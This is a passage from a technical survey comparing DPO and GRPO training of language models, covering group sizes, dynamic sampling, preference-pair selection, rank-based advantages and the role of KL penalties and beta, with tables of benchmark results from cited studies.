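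Singh and colleagues did not test DPO, but online DPO with eight responses per prompt also generates text that it never trains on. Its shorter updates count in a comparison at equal time but not in one at equal tokens. In their runs, where solutions had at most 380 tokens, GRPO spent 61% of its training time on updates. If update time is proportional to the number of responses, training on two of the eight would cut the total time per step, including generation, by almost half. The saving would be smaller for long responses if generating them takes up more of the run.

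### Groups of two and groups of sixteen

Wu and colleagues tested how much performance GRPO loses when it generates far fewer responses. They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems for ten passes, with either two responses per problem (0.15 million in total) or sixteen (1.2 million). Compared with sixteen responses, using two took 21% of the time on average and, according to the paper, kept 98.1% of the performance.

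Some of the losses are larger than that average. The table shows the accuracy with groups of two minus the accuracy with groups of sixteen, in percentage points. The training problems came from either MATH or DAPO-Math-Sub, a random subset of a newer collection. Each accuracy is an average over 32 samples per test problem.

| Model and training problems | Math500 | AMC23 | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Relative training time |
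|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | −0.7 | +2.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math-Sub | −1.9 | −4.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math-Sub | +0.1 | −4.9 | −2.5 | +0.3 | +1.0 | 21% |

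On AMC23, the scores of the models trained on DAPO-Math-Sub fell from 56.6% to 52.2% and from 69.7% to 64.8%. The test has only 40 problems, so each drop amounts to about two of them. With groups of two, the two 1.5-billion-parameter models also scored lower on every test, and chance is unlikely to fully explain that pattern.

A method also looks better when judged by how much of the final accuracy it keeps than by how much of the improvement it keeps. Averaged over the table, the untrained models already had 57% of the accuracy reached by training with groups of sixteen. Groups of two kept 97.4% of that final accuracy, but about 94% of the improvement. Losing 6% of the improvement to generate one-eighth as many responses is still a worthwhile tradeoff for many purposes.

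The chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed on average. The biggest drop was on AIME 2025, where the distilled model's chance fell from 56.4% to 46.8%, a difference of about three problems out of 30.

The experiment changed the number of prompts per batch and the learning rate as well as the group size. To keep 512 responses in each batch, Wu and colleagues used 256 prompts per batch for groups of two and 32 for groups of sixteen. The run with groups of two therefore made about 290 updates, and the run with groups of sixteen made about 2,340. To make up for the smaller number of updates, they raised the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ for groups of two. The results show that these changes work together, but not that group size alone has little effect. The longer run may also have gained most of its accuracy in its first 0.15 million responses.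 Stopping a run with groups of sixteen at that point, with a learning rate chosen for the shorter schedule, would test this.

A further test omitted division by the standard deviation and compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses. Training followed a similar course at all four sizes, but generating more responses in total still raised reward somewhat, at least on the training problems.

### Hard problems in small groups

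Small groups might seem unsuitable for hard problems, since most pairs will contain two wrong answers. But the comparison changes if both group sizes get the same total number of responses. Take a problem with a success rate of $p = 0.05$ and sixteen responses. The chance that one group of sixteen is mixed is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} - 0.05^{16} \approx 0.56$$

A single pair is mixed with probability $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. The chance that at least one of eight separate pairs is mixed is

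$$1 - (1 - 0.095)^8 \approx 0.55$$

The difference is only one percentage point. It comes from the rare cases where two correct responses are in the same pair and every other response is wrong.

The two arrangements do differ in how many wrong responses they use. The table shows the same calculation for a batch of 512 responses to problems with a 5% success rate.

| | Groups of sixteen | Groups of two |
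|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 32 | 256 |
| Expected mixed groups | 18 | 24 |
| Correct responses in mixed groups | 26 | 24 |
| Incorrect responses in mixed groups | 261 | 24 |

Pairing therefore leaves out very few of the rare correct responses. It mostly leaves out additional incorrect ones, which would only make the average over incorrect responses more precise. On very easy problems, incorrect responses are the rare ones, and pairing leaves out mostly correct responses. Losing mostly the more common kind of response may explain why a much smaller group reduces accuracy so little.

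*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found a related pattern in the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter model. With two, four or eight responses per prompt, each update moved the parameters along only about two main directions. Additional responses improved the estimates of those directions without adding new ones. Larger groups still learned faster on GSM8K, so the better estimates helped somewhat.

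Wu and colleagues prove that groups of two are at least as likely as one large group to find a correct answer, provided the policy never gets worse than it was at the start and the total number of responses is equal. The totals are not equal in their main experiment. Over ten passes, each problem received 20 responses with groups of two and 160 with groups of sixteen. If the success rate stayed at 5%, the policy would find at least one correct answer 64% of the time with 20 responses and almost always with 160. In practice, the success rate rises as the policy learns from other problems, which narrows this difference.

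The weight of a correct response also depends on the group size. In standard GRPO, a single correct response among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87, but in a mixed pair it has an advantage of 1. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that mixed groups underweight correct answers to hard problems on average, even without dividing by the standard deviation. Without this division, a correct response at $p = 0.05$ would have an advantage of 0.95 if $p$ were known exactly, but in a mixed pair its advantage is only 0.5 because the mean reward is 0.5. When $p$ is below $1/G$, this underweighting happens in every mixed group.

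The bias applies only to mixed groups, as Yang and colleagues point out. Averaged over all groups, including those with no learning signal, the advantage of a correct response without the division is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,(1-p)$$

The factor in front is 1/2 for pairs and 15/16 for groups of sixteen. It is the same for hard and easy problems, so it acts like a change in the learning rate. Yang and colleagues also report that giving hard problems more weight improved GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The extra weight may be useful even if small groups aren't biased overall.

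### Replacing groups that give no signal

As a policy improves, more of its pairs contain two correct answers. If every problem had a success rate of 90%, a run would have to generate 5.6 pairs on average to get one with a correct and an incorrect answer. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a variant that generates a replacement whenever a pair gives no learning signal. In a longer run on MATH, this variant achieved a higher test score than training with groups of sixteen responses, in less time.

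This practice, called dynamic sampling, comes from the GRPO variant DAPO. Other experiments found less benefit. When Singh and colleagues counted the discarded groups as part of the token budget, dynamic sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points compared with plain GRPO. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, got the best results from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off. The success of Wu and colleagues' variant is compatible with both findings, because they compared it with groups of sixteen, which generate many more responses per prompt to begin with.

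Larger groups reduce the need for replacements. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control, kept the number of attempts per update at 512 and varied the group size. It tested a method that extracts a learning signal from groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The method's benefit over ordinary right-or-wrong rewards was largest with groups of 8, smaller with groups of 16 and almost absent with groups of 32, because the larger groups nearly always contained both successes and failures.

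However, a higher share of mixed groups doesn't guarantee better training. Singh and colleagues chose problems the model was likely to solve about half the time. This raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting with their usual learning rate, but accuracy improved in only some of those settings.

### Meta's group sizes

Lanchantin and colleagues trained GRPO on mathematics with 4, 8 and 12 responses per prompt.

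| Responses per prompt | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.7 | 37.7 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |
| 12 | 57.6 | 38.4 | 32.2 |

Going from four to eight responses per prompt raised all three scores, and going to twelve lowered them slightly. This may not conflict with the near tie between groups of two and sixteen, because Wu and colleagues kept the number of responses per batch constant. Meta instead kept 64 prompts in each batch, so a batch had 256 responses with groups of four and 512 with groups of eight. Much of the lower performance with four responses could come from the smaller batch, which gives a noisier gradient, and some could be chance variation between single runs.

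Group size also affects how GRPO compares with DPO. On Math500, online DPO scored 58.7, which is 0.6 points above GRPO with eight responses but 3.0 points above GRPO with four. Researchers who tested only groups of four might have concluded that the DPO loss was clearly better. Because DPO trained on two responses per prompt, its score also shows that good results on this task do not require many responses in the gradient.

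The best group size depends on the budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses on 7-billion-parameter models. For the same number of unique training samples, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss. For the same amount of computation, small groups were better at low budgets and large groups at high ones. Lian also found that larger groups gave more stable training and higher accuracy.

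Theory suggests the opposite when generating responses takes most of the compute. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that favors spreading a fixed number of responses over more prompts instead of generating more for each prompt. If processing a new prompt takes a lot of compute, the best number of responses per prompt rises, because further responses can reuse that work. The bound covers how well results on a sample generalize to new prompts, not how fast the policy learns.

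### Learning rates at equal budgets

Changing the group size or the number of updates can also change the best learning rate. Singh and colleagues measured how much this matters with their problem-selection method, which beat standard GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B at equal tokens. In a separate study, doubling the learning rate of standard GRPO raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, and it matched the selection method.

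The same adjustment didn't work on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a constant doubled learning rate lowered accuracy by about three points. Starting at the doubled rate and lowering it steadily to zero brought standard GRPO within half a point of the selection method. The advantage of selecting problems was also mostly temporary. In a longer run on Qwen3-0.6B, it shrank from 1.9 points at the original token budget to 0.5 points at twice that budget.

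These effects are larger than the 0.6-point difference between online DPO and GRPO in Meta's Math500 results. Singh and colleagues ran 60 random seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B to establish a gain of 0.8 points.

### DPO and GRPO at equal cost in image generation

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) matched the computation used by DPO and GRPO in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image one token at a time, much as a language model writes text. For both methods, they used about 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed descriptions of objects, their attributes and their positions. They generated four images per prompt with each method and scored them with the same reward model. GRPO trained on all four images, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

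With a reward model called HPS, DPO took about 3.0 hours on eight A100 GPUs, of which 1.51 went to generating the images, 0.83 to scoring them and 0.67 to training. GRPO took 2.9 hours. With a second reward model, DPO took 2.3 hours and GRPO took 2.6. With a third, both took 4.0 hours.

The table shows scores on T2I-CompBench, the in-domain test, and on GenEval, an out-of-domain test with short prompts such as "a photo of [an object]".

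| Source of reward | In-domain, GRPO | In-domain, DPO | Out-of-domain, GRPO | Out-of-domain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO led in-domain by 3.4 to 7.8 points with four reward models and by 2.0 points with a fifth, which the out-of-domain table omits. GRPO led out-of-domain by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Training with DPO lowered the model's GenEval score with two of the reward models.

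The starting model generated all of DPO's images before training, while GRPO generated images during training. Matching the two methods' compute therefore didn't isolate the effect of the loss. Fresh data is the usual explanation for GRPO's lead, but it can't explain DPO's in-domain lead, because DPO had the older data. Some other difference outweighed this disadvantage, whether the loss, the use of extreme pairs or the training settings.

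The opposite results on the two tests could also mean that DPO moved the policy further toward the training task. That would raise scores on similar prompts and could harm performance on others. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, as Tang and colleagues did for text, would help test this explanation.

Tong and colleagues repeated the HPS runs with up to sixteen images per prompt. The in-domain ranking also became less clear as the number of images grew.

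| Images per prompt | In-domain, GRPO | In-domain, DPO | Out-of-domain, GRPO | Out-of-domain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 51.1 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| 12 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| 16 | 52.0 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

In-domain, GRPO kept improving with more images, while DPO peaked at eight. DPO's lead fell from 4.1 points with eight images to 0.9 with sixteen. The paper lists DPO's out-of-domain score with eight images as 55.17, evidently a misprint, since the category scores average 79.2.

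DPO always trained on two images per prompt, so generating more images changed which two it used but not how long training took. Tripling the number of images added only generation and scoring time for DPO, which took 7.7 hours in total, compared with 8.6 for GRPO. Giving both methods the same number of images therefore only roughly equalizes their total time, and the gap widens as the number grows.

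### Fresh responses are also new responses

Online training can also supply more distinct responses when a run repeats its prompts. Meta made 48 passes through 1,000 instruction-following prompts, so online DPO could train on up to 48,000 different pairs, while offline DPO with one stored pair per prompt would have had 1,000.

Meta's offline run may not have been this repetitive. Lanchantin and colleagues describe offline DPO as training on responses generated beforehand, which suggests that the run reused them. But in their diagram, offline training means that the generating model is never updated after the start, so the run could still have sampled new responses from the starting model on every pass. It would then have had about as many responses as the online run, and the gap of 12 to 30 points would be much stronger evidence that freshness matters. If the run reused stored pairs, some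 of that gap could come from repetition.

Sampling new responses from a frozen model on every pass would be a useful control in any such study, because it would keep the number of generated responses equal while the frozen model fell further behind the one being trained. The number of different responses might still be unequal. When entropy collapses, as it did in Meta's online mathematics runs, a policy produces near copies of its earlier responses, so counting responses overstates how much new material it learns from.

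*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) equalizes the number of generated responses in another way, with 19,200 each for GRPO and rejection sampling. GRPO generated its responses over 300 updates, eight responses to each of eight prompts per update. Rejection sampling generated all of its responses before training, 192 for each of 100 prompts, then trained on only the correct ones for several passes. Its learning rate and number of passes were chosen from nine combinations, while GRPO used one fixed recipe. A lead for GRPO therefore couldn't come from generating more responses or from better tuning, but it could still come from fresher responses or from learning from the incorrect ones.

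In the paper's main comparison, on 73 selected prompts, the numbers are no longer equal. Rejection sampling has 14,016 responses, while GRPO still generates 19,200.

Tang and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that the number of generated responses explains only part of the difference between DPO and GRPO. So does Pang and colleagues' comparison of a second training round with a first round on twice as much data.

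The image study allows a similar comparison with nearly equal compute. The original single round of DPO scored 53.9 in-domain. Doubling the number of prompts in that round raised the score to 54.1, and tripling it raised the score to 54.3. A second round, with new images from the updated model and a refreshed reference model, raised it to 55.1. Fresh images therefore seem to have helped more than additional prompts. But the second round's gain came entirely from one category, the spatial relations between objects, and the average over the other five fell slightly.

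## What is lost when scored responses are turned into preference pairs

Even when DPO and GRPO start from the same responses, scored by the same judge, GRPO uses every score in the group, while a DPO pair keeps only two responses and which one scored higher. If the discarded information matters, GRPO could beat online DPO even when both train on fresh data.

### Eight verified responses to one prompt

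If the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and the verifier marks one correct, standard GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

DPO takes one correct and one wrong answer from each group of eight and leaves the other six unused. Both pairs are labeled the same way, one answer preferred and one rejected, even though the policy nearly always fails the first problem and nearly always solves the second.

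GRPO treats these two groups more alike than their advantages suggest. One correct answer with an advantage of 2.65 gets the same total push as seven with 0.38 each. Random pairs distribute the push in the same way on average, because the lone correct answer appears in every possible pair, while each of the seven appears in one pair out of seven. Losing the success rate matters more when these groups are compared with one that has four correct answers. In that group, GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1, so the correct answers and the incorrect answers each get a total push of 4 instead of 2.65. DPO gives all three groups the same weight, as the earlier comparison of prompt weights showed.

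Using the other six responses would make the update more precise. Suppose every response's gradient is equally noisy and the reference model equals the policy. If four of the eight answers are correct, averaging over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer removes 75% of the noise compared with picking one such pair at random. If only one answer is correct, or only one is incorrect, averaging removes just 43%, because that answer is in every pair.

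Neither DPO nor GRPO gets a training signal from groups in which all eight answers are correct or all are wrong. Neither can distinguish a nearly correct answer from nonsense, because the verifier gives both a zero. Pairing loses no information about the size of score differences here, since every correct answer scores one point more than every wrong one.

### Using every correct-incorrect pair

The loss with which Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use the responses that DPO discards is called GroupDPO. With $k$ correct responses out of $G$, it is

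$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GroupDPO}} = \frac{1}{k(G-k)}\sum_{\text{correct } i}\;\sum_{\text{incorrect } j}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_i, y_j)$$

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, studied the same loss under the name All-Pairs. A direct implementation needs a lot of memory because the gradient for each response depends on the others in its group. *GroupDPO* therefore computes one weight per response first and then trains on the responses separately, which gives the same gradient. The table compares these weights with GRPO's advantages for the first update, leaving out constant factors such as $\beta$.

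| Correct answers | GRPO, each correct / incorrect | One DPO pair | All pairs, each correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.5 / −0.5, six unused | 0.50 / −0.07 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.5 / −0.5, six unused | 0.13 / −0.13 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.5 / −0.5, six unused | 0.07 / −0.50 |

Averaging over all pairs restores the unused responses in the same proportions as in GRPO, but not the success rate, because the weights on each side still add up to 0.5 in every row.

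In Meta's mathematics runs, GroupDPO did not change validation reward or entropy much, either alone or combined with the GRPO loss. Lanchantin and colleagues multiplied the GRPO loss by 0.01 or 0.001 when combining the two.

The combined loss was a weak test of whether GRPO adds anything. For a single prompt, GRPO's gradient initially points in the same direction as GroupDPO's, so adding the GRPO term mostly changes how much each prompt counts. The term was also small. By the formula as printed, with four of eight answers correct and the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, it lengthens the initial gradient by 40% at the larger scale and 4% at the smaller one.

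The null result for GroupDPO suggests that leaving out the unused responses did not hurt DPO much in that setting, so their absence is unlikely to hide a large advantage of the DPO loss over GRPO. Extra responses could still help, since the result comes from only one model and one task. Scores in the same study also varied by about 1.5 points between neighboring DPO settings for no apparent reason, so a one-point gain could easily go unnoticed.

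### A second test of group losses

Leng and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion than Meta's researchers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base online on mathematics problems, using a rule to check answers. Besides All-Pairs, they tried three other losses that use the whole group. Margin compares the average log-ratio of the correct responses with that of the incorrect responses. MPO raises the correct responses' share of a total over the group. Softmax compares each correct response with all the incorrect ones, giving more weight to those the policy favors most.

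They also ran each loss with and without the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used. The table shows their average over six tests and a separate average, calculated from their scores, over the three larger ones (Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench).

| Loss | Six tests, without likelihood term | Six tests, with it | Three larger tests, without it | Three larger tests, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
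| DPO, one random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| All-Pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 | 59.4 | 57.8 |
| Margin | 46.6 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 | 55.6 | 60.1 |

On the six-test average, every group loss beats the single pair. All-Pairs, which Meta also tested, leads by 2.4 points without the likelihood term and 0.9 with it. But the 0.9-point lead comes from the small AMC23 and AIME tests. On the three larger tests, All-Pairs with the likelihood term is 1.1 points behind the single pair. The evidence that All-Pairs helps in online mathematics training is therefore weak, and the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

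The gains were clearer in some of the paper's offline runs, where several models had written the responses and the two sides of each group were the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model averaged 48.5 across all benchmarks with one random pair and 50.9 to 52.0 with the group losses. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 to 3.1 points. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gained nothing, scoring 32.8 with the single pair and 31.8 to 32.8 with the groups.

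Leaving out responses may lose more information offline than online. An online run samples new responses at the next step, so a similar response may soon replace one that DPO leaves out. With a fixed dataset of one pair per prompt, the information in the omitted responses is unavailable for the whole run. These experiments don't test that explanation, since the offline and online runs also used different models, tasks and judges.

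### Choosing the pair from graded scores

A verifier gives all correct responses the same reward, so Meta's random choice among them loses no information about their scores. A reward model ranks all eight responses, so the choice of pair matters more. For instruction following, Meta paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests that the preferred response matters most. For each prompt, the researchers used a reward model to sort five existing responses into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations, starting from a Llama-3.1-8B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The results below are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates for the UltraFeedback dataset.

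| What changed | Pairing, preferred / rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Low / worst | 25.8 |
| | Medium / worst | 26.7 |
| | High / worst | 30.9 |
| Both at the extremes | Best / worst | 36.5 |
| Rejected response | Best / low | 34.5 |
| | Best / medium | 34.2 |
| | Best / high | 33.6 |

Replacing a low-scoring preferred response with the best one adds 10.7 points, while replacing a high-scoring rejected response with the worst one adds only 2.9. In another test, widening the score gap by choosing worse rejected responses while keeping the preferred ones the same added 0.8 to 1.4 points. The paper also cites earlier work in which pairing the best response with a random other one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

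When the scores are graded, a random pair can therefore represent DPO poorly, because its preferred response is often mediocre. This fits another result from Leng and colleagues, who found that the advantage of the group losses shrank but didn't disappear when they gave single-pair DPO the best and worst responses instead of random ones.

These pairing experiments don't show whether including the size of the score gap in the loss would help, because DPO received only the label "better" in all of them. A wider gap changed which text the model learned to avoid, but not the weight the loss gave to the comparison.

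### Replacing scores with ranks

To find out whether the sizes of reward-model scores help GRPO, one can remove them and keep everything else. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, did this with a variant called Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. It sorts the responses by score and gives the best an advantage of 2, the worst −2 and the others evenly spaced values in between:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

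The following table applies GRPO, GOPO and best-against-worst DPO to four invented scores.

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage | Role in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 1.73 | 2.00 | Preferred |
| 5.1 | −0.50 | 0.67 | Unused |
| 5.0 | −0.58 | −0.67 | Unused |
| 4.9 | −0.65 | −2.00 | Rejected |

GRPO treats the last three responses almost alike. GOPO pushes the second up and the fourth down strongly, although their scores differ by only 0.2. DPO likewise trains the model to avoid only the fourth response. Standard GRPO also loses some information about the size of the score differences, because it divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all four scores by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. Meta's version omits that division and keeps the absolute differences.

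Whether ranks or score sizes are better depends on the reward model's errors. If the scores are accurate, it is correct to treat the last three responses alike, as GRPO does, and GOPO turns a negligible difference into a large one. But if the model's extreme scores are unreliable, using ranks limits their influence. In a group of eight with one outlier and seven equal scores, the outlier's GRPO advantage is 2.65, while GOPO's advantages never exceed 2. Choi and colleagues expect ranks to be more reliable because reward models learn from comparisons between responses.

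They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summaries of online posts (TL;DR) and on chat (UltraChat), with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared GOPO's responses with those of GRPO after the same number of updates. The table gives GOPO's win rates, averaged over the three sampling temperatures the paper reports.

| Task and model | All checkpoints | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
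| Summaries, 1.7B | 55% | 56% |
| Summaries, 4B | 53% | 51% |
| Summaries, 8B | 57% | 56% |
| Chat, 1.7B | 51% | 52% |
| Chat, 4B | 53% | 54% |
| Chat, 8B | 53% | 57% |

GOPO won slightly more than half of the comparisons in every row and reached GRPO's highest validation reward in about half as many updates. The smallest model also scored better at earlier checkpoints on IFEval, which tests precise instructions that a program can check.

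This is evidence that GRPO doesn't need the sizes of reward-model scores on these tasks, but the gain may not come from removing noise. With eight responses, GOPO's squared advantages are on average 1.7 times as large as GRPO's. This strengthens the reward term relative to the KL penalty, and Choi and colleagues report that GOPO moved away from the starting model faster. They compared the methods at equal numbers of updates, not at equal KL divergence. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much of the gain comes from the larger updates alone.

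The study did not include DPO, so it doesn't show that two extreme responses are as good as a full ranking. But it makes the loss of score sizes a less likely reason that DPO falls behind GRPO when both use a reward model. This is consistent with Meta's chat results, where DPO trained on best-against-worst pairs usually scored higher than GRPO trained with the raw scores.

Ranks would not suit right-or-wrong rewards because the formula would have to order tied responses arbitrarily. In a group of eight wrong answers, one would get an advantage of 2 and another −2.

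### When the judge and the source of the text differ

Converting scores into pairs discards information that both methods could have used. A larger problem in many comparisons is that the two methods are trained on different kinds of feedback. DPO may learn from human preferences or from pairs written and labeled by a stronger model, while GRPO learns from a verifier. A person choosing between two explanations may reward clarity and overlook an algebra mistake, whereas a typical mathematics verifier checks only the final answer.

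If a stronger model wrote the preferred responses, DPO can also teach the policy solutions that it would rarely have found itself. GRPO in its usual form learns only from the policy's own responses, so comparing DPO with GRPO is partly comparing imitation with trial and error.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines a form of DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones during training. It derives that, for a small $\beta$, the DPO gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a KL penalty, so training mostly imitates those responses. In experiments on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 79.7% on GSM8K, only slightly above the 35.8 and 79.5% from fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Generating fresh rejected responses added little, so a run that refreshes only those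 responses is a poor test of whether fresh data helps.

A fair comparison would give both methods responses from the same policy and labels from the same judge, as Meta's study did. To measure the value of human preferences or stronger-model solutions, an experimenter should vary those separately and hold the loss fixed.

### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

Some projects use both methods in sequence, and readers may want to compare the gain from each stage. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters in four stages. The first two trained it to imitate correct solutions, many of them from DeepSeek-R1. The third was DPO, and the fourth was reinforcement learning with a verifier.

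| After this stage | AIME 2024 | Math500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Imitation, large dataset | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Imitation, selected problems | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

DPO added 4.3 points on Math500 and 0.7 on GPQA Diamond, while the reinforcement learning that followed added 1.0 and 3.0. These gains don't show which method is better, because the two started from different models. The model got 10.7% of the Math500 problems wrong before DPO but only 6.4% before reinforcement learning, which therefore had less room to improve the score. Reinforcement learning may also have benefited from what the model had learned during DPO.

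The model also trained on different responses in the two stages. The DPO pairs reused solutions that the researchers had collected for imitation, and the rejected responses were wrong solutions that they would otherwise have thrown away. Reinforcement learning used new responses from the model being trained. It also allowed sequences of up to 25,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for DPO, and lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first half of training.

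The reinforcement-learning stage, which builds on GRPO, discards some of the same information as DPO. For the hardest problems, the researchers sometimes needed 128 responses to get a single correct one. They kept all the correct responses to such problems and an equal number of randomly chosen wrong ones. In the full group of 128, the one correct response would have an advantage of 11.3 and each wrong one −0.09. After rebalancing, the two remaining responses have advantages of +1 and −1, which, like a DPO pair, don't reflect the original success rate.

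Xu and colleagues at Microsoft report that their recipe was more stable than DAPO, whose accuracy on AIME fell during training. They also changed the choice of prompts and the temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebalancing. The result still suggests that a small model can learn from balanced groups that don't show how rare the correct answers were.

To compare DPO with reinforcement learning in this project, the researchers would have had to train two copies of the model from the end of the second stage, one with each method, using the same problems, fresh responses and verifier. The published results follow a single sequence of stages, so they show that each stage improved this model in that order, but not which method would have improved it more from the same starting point.

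## KL penalties and the choice of reference model

DPO and GRPO can also differ in how far they let the policy move from its starting model. A policy that moves further usually earns more reward, at least at first, so a loss can look better simply because its run was less constrained. Papers usually describe the constraint by a coefficient, $\beta$, but two runs with the same $\beta$ are not equally constrained, because $\beta$ has a different role in each loss and some runs replace the reference model during training.

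### What KL divergence measures

The KL divergence from the reference model is an average over responses that the current policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

The logarithm is the term $h_\theta(y)$ in the DPO loss. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. The logarithms of the ratios of policy to reference probability are 0.59 and −1.61, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.37. The drift adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens.

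This version is the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's responses, which gives 0.51 in the same example. Song, Swamy and colleagues point out in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that stored responses from the reference model are enough to measure the forward KL, but measuring the reverse KL requires new samples from the policy.

### Beta in the DPO loss

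DPO multiplies the margin between the two responses, $h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$, by $\beta$ and applies the sigmoid to the result, $m$. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ then scales the pair's gradient, and it shrinks as $m$ grows.

| Margin | Weight with $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight with $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

With the smaller $\beta$, the policy can separate the two responses much further before the loss stops pushing them apart. If people prefer one response 88% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the margin is 2, which means a margin of 20 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 200 with $\beta = 0.01$.

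The gradient also has $\beta$ in front of the weight, so DPO learns nothing when $\beta = 0$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the gradient larger at first. At a margin of zero, the product of $\beta$ and the weight is 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.005 with $\beta = 0.01$. The product is larger with $\beta = 0.01$ only when the margin exceeds about 31.

### Beta in GRPO

In GRPO, $\beta$ sets the penalty, in units of reward, for drifting from the reference model, and a run with $\beta = 0$ still learns from its advantages. Papers don't always use different symbols for this coefficient and DPO's. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses $\beta$ for both, while *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) uses $\beta$ for DPO's and $\gamma$ for GRPO's.

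With right-or-wrong rewards, the KL penalty is often too small to matter. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time. Among policies that always solve it, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. That divergence is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.0023, while the average reward rises by 0.9. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.23.

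Mroueh trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with $\beta = 0.1$, and its average success rate on the test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. His formula for standard GRPO predicts a final success rate above 99.999% on a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts. The formula assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, but one pass of gradient training does not. So training length and learning rate probably limited this run more than the penalty did.

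The penalty's exact form matters too. For each sampled token, GRPO usually computes

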